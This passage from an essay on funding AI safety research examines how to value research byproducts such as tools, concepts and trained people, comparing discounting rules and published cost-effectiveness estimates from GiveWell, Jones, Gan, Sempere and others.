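### Flat percentages, ceilings and tie-breakers

Few funders will estimate a prior and an error for every proposal, but simpler rules exist. This table applies them to the invented agenda and to the much weaker programme whose author copied the analyst's 5 bp of byproducts and treated them as certain. It leaves the estimates for the main goals unadjusted and ignores the other outcomes.

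| Treatment of byproducts | Invented agenda | Weaker programme |
|---|---|---|
| Count in full | 11.2 bp | 5.5 bp |
| Shrink with the normal formula | 10.3 bp | 1.45 bp |
| Count a flat 25% | 10.3 bp | 1.75 bp |
| Limit to 20% of the total | 11.2 bp | 0.63 bp |
| Use only to break ties | 10 bp | 0.5 bp |

A flat percentage cut is quick to apply, and applicants can't argue with it. Karnofsky objected to such cuts because the right size depends on the error, the prior and the distance between the estimate and the prior. Keeping a flat 25% of the estimate gives the same result as the formula when the estimate is 3 bp. An applicant who claims 12 bp would keep 3 bp under the flat rule but only 1.65 bp under the formula, and even less if the larger estimate also has a larger error.

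GiveWell has used a more detailed method for effects outside its main models, which Joshi (2022) describes in *GiveWell’s approach to supplementary adjustments uses questionable priors*. Staff guessed each effect's size as a percentage of the programme's value, then scored the effect from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria: how well they could justify it, how easily they could model it and how consistently they had treated it elsewhere. They counted 10% of the guess for each point. For deworming, staff guessed 40% for long-run benefits other than higher income but gave them only one point, so they added 4%. For malaria nets, they guessed 10% for prevented stillbirths and gave them nine points, so they added 9%.

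Joshi's main criticism was that this method also shrinks harms. GiveWell guessed that deworming programmes lose 35% of their value because some people would get the pills anyway, but it deducted only 14% because the evidence was poor, which made the programmes look better. On the analyst's ladder, multiplying everything uncertain by 25% would shrink the harm row from −1 to −0.25 bp. This would add 0.75 bp to the total, more than the byproducts are worth after the same cut.

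A ceiling protects well against padding. It barely affects an agenda with a strong main goal, and it almost eliminates the weaker programme's borrowed 5 bp. But it cuts honest claims in the same way as padded ones. It would also reward an applicant for exaggerating the main goal, since every extra 1 bp claimed for that goal allows another 0.25 bp of byproducts. If a programme's real purpose is to train people, the funder should judge it as a training programme. GiveWell also uses plausibility caps, which limit a single effect and don't depend on the rest of the programme. A funder could similarly decide that no research tool counts for more than 1 bp without unusual evidence.

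Using byproducts only as a tie-breaker keeps guesses about them out of most decisions. GiveWell (2026) calls its own estimates "extremely rough" and likewise relies heavily on other factors, such as an organisation's track record, when two estimates are close. It sets no standard percentage for unmodelled benefits.

The difficulty is in defining a tie. Suppose main goals within 25% of each other count as tied, and three programmes look like this:

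| Programme | Main goal | Byproducts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 bp | 3.5 bp |
| B | 12 bp | 1 bp |
| C | 14.4 bp | 0 bp |

A ties with B and wins on byproducts, and B ties with C and wins on byproducts. But C beats A outright, so the rule gives no consistent ranking. It also doesn't help a funder that compares a single proposal with a fixed limit, such as $1.5 million per basis point.

For a first look at many proposals, a funder can probably just discount the benefits, and only the benefits, by a flat percentage and cap any single claim. Where byproducts could decide a large grant, the funder should write down the prior and the error so that others can dispute them.

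### Discounting the same doubt twice

The analyst has already reduced her 3 bp to 1.0 bp for correlation with failure and for obsolescence. Whether she should now shrink it as well depends on what the prior describes. If the 0.5 bp is what past byproducts turned out to be worth after some had gone out of date or proved useless, it already reflects both problems, and she should compare it with the 1.0 bp. Her cuts reduce the error too, to about 1 bp if they were exact and perhaps 1.5 bp since they are guesses. The weight is then 31%, and the adjusted value is

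31% × 1.0 + 69% × 0.5 ≈ 0.65 bp

If she instead shrinks the original 3 bp to 0.75 bp and then applies the two cuts, she gets 0.25 bp. That is half the average for similar programmes, even though each of her estimates was above it. She has counted obsolescence and failure twice, in the prior and in the cuts. The 0.25 bp would be right only if the prior described byproducts when they were new, in a world where other groups could still use them.

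The critic Noah Haber recommended that GiveWell rank programmes by a low estimate, such as the 20th percentile, to guard against the optimizer's curse. GiveWell replied in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it already adjusts the inputs. For example, it counts only 13% of the income gain in the main deworming study, so a second cut to the final result would penalise deworming twice for the same weak evidence. GiveWell prefers to adjust inputs because its staff have better intuitions about whether a rise in income is plausible than about whether a cost-effectiveness figure is. It also admitted that it had used some raw data without adjustment. Noisy tests of insecticide resistance had led it to reduce the value of malaria nets by 59% in Chad but only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria.

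Titotal agrees that correcting for the curse on top of the 13% would be a mistake, but is not fully convinced by GiveWell's defence. If two programmes have had equal scrutiny and one remains far less certain, ranking by best estimates may still favour it. They disagree about whether GiveWell's inputs are its considered beliefs, which nobody can check without knowing the true values.

After further research on a shortlisted proposal, the new estimate and its error should replace the old ones, with no extra discount for caution. If interviews with likely users confirmed the 1.0 bp estimate and reduced its error to 0.5 bp, its weight would rise to 80% and the adjusted value to 0.9 bp.

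## Whether published AI safety estimates count partial outcomes

The analyst made up the 0.5 bp she used as the average for similar programmes. In practice she would want to take it from other people's estimates, so she needs to know whether they count byproducts. Mostly they don't. Some leave out partial outcomes, and others fold them into one curve or one overall judgement, from which nobody can separate them.

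All but one of the published sources compared below give a number for what AI safety work achieves or how much of it is worth funding. The exception is Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI, which explains a grant to a particular agenda in unusual detail. The comparison covers four points for each source: which outcomes it treats as possible, whether it includes byproducts, how it handles overlap and correlation, and what unit it uses.

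### One more career

Several people have estimated how much the risk would fall if one more person worked on AI safety. One estimate uses the microdoom, a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, which is a hundredth of a basis point. It assumes that 350 people work in the field, that returns are logarithmic, and that a workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. One more person then removes

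20% × ln(351/350) / ln(100,000) ≈ 0.00005

which the model reports as 49 microdooms, or about half a basis point.

The model also has two simpler versions. The first assumes that the 350 people have already removed 10 percentage points of risk and that a tenth of them account for 90% of that reduction. The average person has then removed 286 microdooms and the median person 31. The second assumes that the field removes 10 percentage points at a steady rate as it grows from 350 people to 10,000, so each newcomer removes about 10 microdooms.

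The 286 figure overstates what a newcomer would add. On the logarithmic curve, the first 350 people remove about 291 microdooms each, but the next person removes only 49. At 1,100 people, a more recent count of the field, the next person removes about 16.

What the person produces makes no difference in any version. If each of the invented agenda's 20 trainees spends ten years of a 40-year career on safety, the logarithmic curve puts their value at about 2.5 bp with 350 people in the field and 0.8 bp with 1,100. The analyst's guess of 2 bp lies between the two, but she can't use the curve to work out how much of that value would come from their papers, their teaching or their use of the agenda's tool.

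A 2022 estimate assumed a chance, such as 10%, that alignment researchers would avert a disaster that would otherwise happen, and divided it by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that 500 researchers would have much more than half the chance of 1,000, so one more researcher adds less than the average. The estimate's author added a correction based on how much lower the chance would be if the community were half as large.

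In the first version of the estimate, the author wrote that unexpected harms were unlikely to outweigh the benefits. Another commenter in the same discussion then listed several ways they might: safety research can give decision-makers false confidence, spread dangerous ideas, or draw people into making AI more capable. The author rewrote the passage to take these more seriously, but did not give any of them a probability.

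In 2026 a university student deciding on a career published an estimate that assumes each doubling of cumulative safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by 5% of its current level. The student assumed a default risk of 0.75% and a personal contribution of 1.7 quality-adjusted years before advanced AI arrived, on top of about 15,000 years from everyone else. The estimate also assumes that 30% of the student's contribution would not have happened otherwise. Multiplying these inputs gives about 0.02 microdooms. After counting future generations, the student valued the work as highly as giving $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's recommended charities.

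In May the student added a correction. The post had attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a forecasting group whose actual 2022 estimate was 25%, and had also cited a nonexistent January 2026 forecast from the group. The student could not remember where the 0.75% came from, warned that other numbers were probably wrong too, and stood by the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Changing only the 0.75% to 25% makes the risk reduction 33 times as large, about 0.6 microdooms.

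The 5% figure is also poorly sourced. The student took it from a forum commenter's suggestion of 5–10% per doubling, and the same range appears as an aside in the discussion of the 2022 estimate. The analyst also used 5% per doubling, along with 15,000 years of past work, when she converted researcher-years into basis points. Any agreement between her figures and the student's is therefore not evidence that either is right.

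Recruiting other people could be a researcher's most valuable byproduct, but career estimates tend to treat it as a separate activity. *How much does work in AI safety help the world* suggests modifying its method to estimate the value of outreach, funding or steering the field. It also offers a threshold for judging safety careers. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, so an equal share of influence over the future is at least one in 10 billion. A safety career that looks much less likely than that to make the difference is probably not the best use of someone's share. Even 0.02 microdooms is about 200 times the threshold.

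### A byproduct that decides the answer

One published model quantifies a byproduct. It compares spending on AI alignment in general with spending on making aligned AI good for animals. In the model, solving alignment costs between $1 billion and $1 trillion, probably in the upper part of that range, and the field succeeds if its total spending exceeds the unknown cost. This gives a 12% chance of success.

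The model counts growth of the field as a byproduct. Because almost nobody works on AI and animals yet, it assumes that each dollar spent there attracts more money and people, and it multiplies that dollar's value by between 1 and 10. It applies no multiplier to general alignment because that field is already popular enough.

With the multiplier for one byproduct, which the modeller chose by intuition, money for the animal problem does 2.7 times as much for animals as money for general alignment, though the 90% range runs from 0.34 to 7.9. Without the multiplier, money for general alignment does 1.5 times as much for animals as money for the animal problem. Leaving out this byproduct therefore changes the ratio by a factor of about four and reverses the ranking.

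The modeller also points out that the inputs are not really independent. For example, someone who thinks today's alignment methods will fail may also think they are bad for animals. General alignment has no multiplier, which may undervalue its neglected branches, where most moonshots are.

### Safety as something money buys

Economists usually ask how much society should spend on safety, and they have little reason to follow individual projects. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses a curve on which extinction risk falls smoothly as spending rises:

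risk = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, x is spending, and α is how effective the spending is. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The first year's GDP therefore lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, and the second lowers it by another 0.125. Jones finds that spending 15.8% of GDP each year for a decade would be optimal, even if future generations are given no weight.

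Jones's curve is a bad way to judge a single grant. American GDP is roughly $29 trillion, so the first dollars on the curve remove risk at about $0.8 trillion per basis point. At that rate, the invented agenda's $20 million would remove about 0.00002 bp. Jones asked whether large spending could be justified on cautious assumptions, and found that it could. He did not estimate what the best available project would achieve.

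In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) assign values to several possible futures, from abundance to extinction either immediately after an AI takeover or later. They find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction. They estimate what safety is worth regardless of what produces it, so they don't count the byproducts of research.

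*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the research itself in more detail. An AI company initially uses 50% of its computing power to make models more capable, 5% to make them safer and 45% to serve customers. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers the danger from then on, so knowledge gained earlier lowers it for longer.

In the main scenario, Gan assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe if the company keeps those shares of computing power, and does not try to estimate the real risk. Moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the probability to 51%. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months in which AI becomes far more capable.

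A useful tool and a useful theorem would both add to the stock of knowledge in Gan's model, which doesn't value them separately. The only side effect Gan treats separately is a harmful one, that safety research may also speed up capabilities. Gan finds that without this spillover, a company loses little by committing to a fixed rule for dividing its computing power, even before it knows how well safety research works.

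### What a smooth curve already contains

A curve that relates total effort to risk includes byproducts without listing them separately. Suppose researchers doubled their work and risk fell by 5%. Some of that fall would come from finished methods, some from tools that others adopted, and some from students who later did better work than their teachers. Anyone who accepts the 5% as the full effect has already counted all three and should not add them again.

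The 5% is a guess, so whether the curve counts byproducts depends on which outcomes the person who guessed it was considering. If she was thinking only of finished safety methods, the curve leaves byproducts out, though the formula is the same as if she had included them.

A smooth curve may not involve partial progress. In Jones's baseline, spending a year's GDP removes 25 of the 50 removable basis points of risk. This could mean that society is certain to remove half of the removable risk, or that it has an even chance of removing all of it or none. The average risk is the same in both cases, so Jones's planner would spend the same amount. Cotton-Barratt's curve for problems of unknown difficulty is explicitly of the second kind. In Gan's model, by contrast, every addition to the stock of knowledge lowers the risk a little.

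The invented agenda shows how far apart the two ways of counting can be. At $500,000 per researcher-year, $20 million buys 40 years of work. With 15,000 years already done, a 20% risk and a 5% cut per doubling, the 40 years remove

log₂(15,040/15,000) × 5% × 2,000 bp ≈ 0.4 bp

at a price of about $52 million per basis point. The main goal alone was worth 10 bp on the ladder. The difference arises because the curve treats the agenda as 40 years of average research, while the ladder accepts the claim that this team has a 2% chance of something extraordinary. A funder who doubts that claim might reasonably prefer the 0.4 bp.

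Adding the trainees' later work to the estimate could count some of its value twice. The trainees do 200 more years of research after the grant ends, worth about 2 bp on the same curve. If the 5% covers only the direct results of research, the total is 2.4 bp. If it also covers the value of attracting and training people through research, some of the 2 bp is already included in the 0.4 bp, and in the estimates for every other project in the field.

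The curve also gives the same estimate for any two agendas that employ equally good researchers for the same time, so it would not distinguish a team that publishes its software as it goes from one that works in secret until it has a complete proof. A funder choosing between them needs an explicit count of byproducts, even a crude one.

An abstract published by the Future of Life Institute describes an early project that planned to compare direct safety work with theory and capacity building under different assumed dates for human-level AI. But that comparison treats capacity as something the funder deliberately funds rather than as a byproduct. An agenda that pursued a proof and trained people along the way would still have needed estimates for both the proof and the training.

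### Putting values on actual grants

In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to compare nine grants. Besides research projects, the grants funded fellowships, a retraining programme and scholarships for two students, which were mainly meant to train people.

The researchers estimated how much difference each grant had made, relative to the others. Sempere asked about the grant rather than the project, because another funder might have paid for the same project. The researchers could then count starting a new field or giving Open Philanthropy influence as part of a grant's value, but each had to combine these effects with everything else in one number.

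Five of the six researchers first estimated the grants' value using two different methods, and a researcher's two 90% ranges for the same grant often did not overlap. After an hour's discussion the researchers mostly agreed, though Sempere thought their final ranges were too narrow. Many attributed most of the value to a single grant. One attributed 71% of the total to research on the global politics of AI at Oxford, by the group now called GovAI, and 21% to the two students' scholarships.

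A reader of the results pointed out that if a line of research has an 80% chance of being useless, it is unclear whether a judge should multiply her estimate by 0.2 or report a wider range with most of it near zero. Sempere said he had not made clear whether he wanted expected values or actual ones. An outcome ladder would solve this problem.

He also estimated GovAI's effect directly, in basis points. He assumed a 12% chance that someone would build artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30% chance that, if so, it would happen in Britain, and a 90% chance that, if it did, Google DeepMind would be the builder. He also assumed that GovAI would raise the chance of a good result from 50% to 55%, mainly because Allan Dafoe, who had led GovAI, now worked on strategy and governance at DeepMind.

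Sempere's answer was 8.1 bp, but his inputs give

12% × 30% × 90% × 5 percentage points ≈ 16 bp

He seems to have multiplied by the initial 50% as well. When he replaced the single numbers with ranges, he reported 52 bp, but his published ranges multiply to only about 5 bp. He probably misplaced a decimal point. His conclusion that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity doesn't depend on this, because even 5 bp would be worth $500 million at the lowest price in Zhang's range, and GovAI cost far less than that.

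The steps are at least explicit enough for someone else to check. One commenter found the estimate too optimistic, but also objected that it left out field-building, the way GovAI was likely to do the most good. The estimate counted one researcher's move to an influential job, but none of the other moves that might follow.

### The answers side by side

| Estimate | Possible outcomes | Byproducts | Overlap and correlation | Unit |
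|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Cause model | Success, no effect or harm | Harm only | Independent inputs | Years of life per $1,000 |
| CAIS's research-year models | Any amount of research | Researchers only | Ignores interactions between programmes | QARYs |
| FutureSearch's forecasts | Adopted or not | Adopted results only | No adjustment | Chance of uptake |
| Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI | Described in words | Several, without values | No adjustment | None |
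| Future-improvement calculation | Any change in takeover risk or in later futures | Inside the totals | Lower return on extra money | Share of the future's value |
| Cook and Corlouer's spending model | Any amount of research | Knowledge and people, in one stock | One stock | Timing of spending |
| Microdoom model | Any fall in risk | Inside the curve | One curve | Microdooms |
| 2022 career estimate | Disaster averted or not | Harms, in words | Correction for field size | Expected lives |
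| 2026 career estimate | Any fall in risk | Inside the curve | Replaceability only | Donations to GiveWell |
| Alignment and animals | Solved or not | Field growth, for one option | Independent inputs | Ratio of benefits per dollar |
| Jones | Extinction or survival | Inside the curve | One curve | Share of GDP |
| Growiec and Prettner | Several futures | None | Not relevant | Willingness to pay |
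| Gan | Catastrophe or not | Inside the stock, plus faster capabilities | One stock | Chance of catastrophe |
| Sempere's grant comparison | Any value, including harm | Inside each judgement | Left to the judges | Value relative to other grants |
| Sempere's GovAI estimate | AI goes well or badly | One person's new job | Each step depends on the last | Basis points |

None of these estimates includes values for all three of a tool, a concept and trained people, so none subtracts the overlap between them. The analyst also could not take her prior from the table, because the units differ and some estimates include byproducts in a curve without giving a separate figure she could average.

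No public estimate for a particular alignment agenda seems to give each partial outcome its own probability and value. Dalrymple and colleagues describe stages of partial success for guaranteed safe AI, and Open Philanthropy listed MIRI's byproducts individually, but neither assigned values to them. The animal model quantifies field growth, but for a whole field rather than one agenda. *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review* attributes much of its project's expected impact to learning whether that kind of project can work. This is information value, but the project compared charities and did not do alignment research.

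### Why there are so few

In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Sempere (2021) examined whether one could make estimates like GiveWell's for organisations trying to improve the long-term future. He ended with lists of unanswered questions and no comparable totals. One difficulty was that the results easiest to count may be a small part of an organisation's value. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, for example, measured itself mainly by the careers it had changed, but believed that these captured only a minority of its impact. Sempere had found that estimating the measurable part and scaling it up led to large errors.

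In *Shallow review of cost-effectivness of technical AI safety orgs*, Kniejski asked for between $500 and $3,000 to compare AI safety organisations, but turned the money down after concluding that nobody knows how to do this for technical research. Kniejski found only four earlier efforts: one by CAIS, one by Sempere and two about training programmes. The plan was to judge research by citations and field-building by what participants went on to do. A programme that did both would have needed some correction for overlap, since participants also write papers.

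*Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (Eevee, 2023) raised the question more generally. One reply came from Larks, who had reviewed alignment charities every year but stopped because the reviews had become a huge and somewhat painful job and it was never clear how many people they helped.

People discussing the lack of a GiveWell for AI safety later gave more reasons. Any estimate needs invented inputs that readers will disagree about, and changing them can transform the result. The field also moves too fast. A line of research can go out of fashion within a few years, while one study of the kind GiveWell uses took about eight years from start to publication. AI safety also has fewer small donors to use the estimates, and publishing a low one is unpleasant in a field where most people know each other.

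The time needed for a rough estimate is a weaker excuse. The comparison of nine grants took 20 to 40 hours, and Sempere guessed that the equivalent of half to two full-time jobs could cover every grant in the effective altruism movement each year. But he recommended slower methods for important decisions, and the conflicting first answers suggest he was right to do so.

Large funders may well have better estimates that they don't publish. A Longview Philanthropy staff member said in the discussion that the organization uses cost-effectiveness estimates when it advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. Another participant pointed out that such funders gain little from publishing, because they will have money to give whether or not they publish, and publishing exposes them to criticism. Outsiders can't tell whether the private estimates include partial outcomes.

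One suggestion from the same discussion is for evaluators to publish a project's value under each of several worldviews instead of a single figure. This would suit byproducts particularly well, and the analyst already has most of the numbers. Before any loss from obsolescence, she valued the byproducts at 1 bp if alignment is hard for every method and at 6 bp if the agenda fails because of an obstacle specific to it. A reader who disagrees with her about the causes of failure would find these two figures more useful than her average of 1.8 bp.
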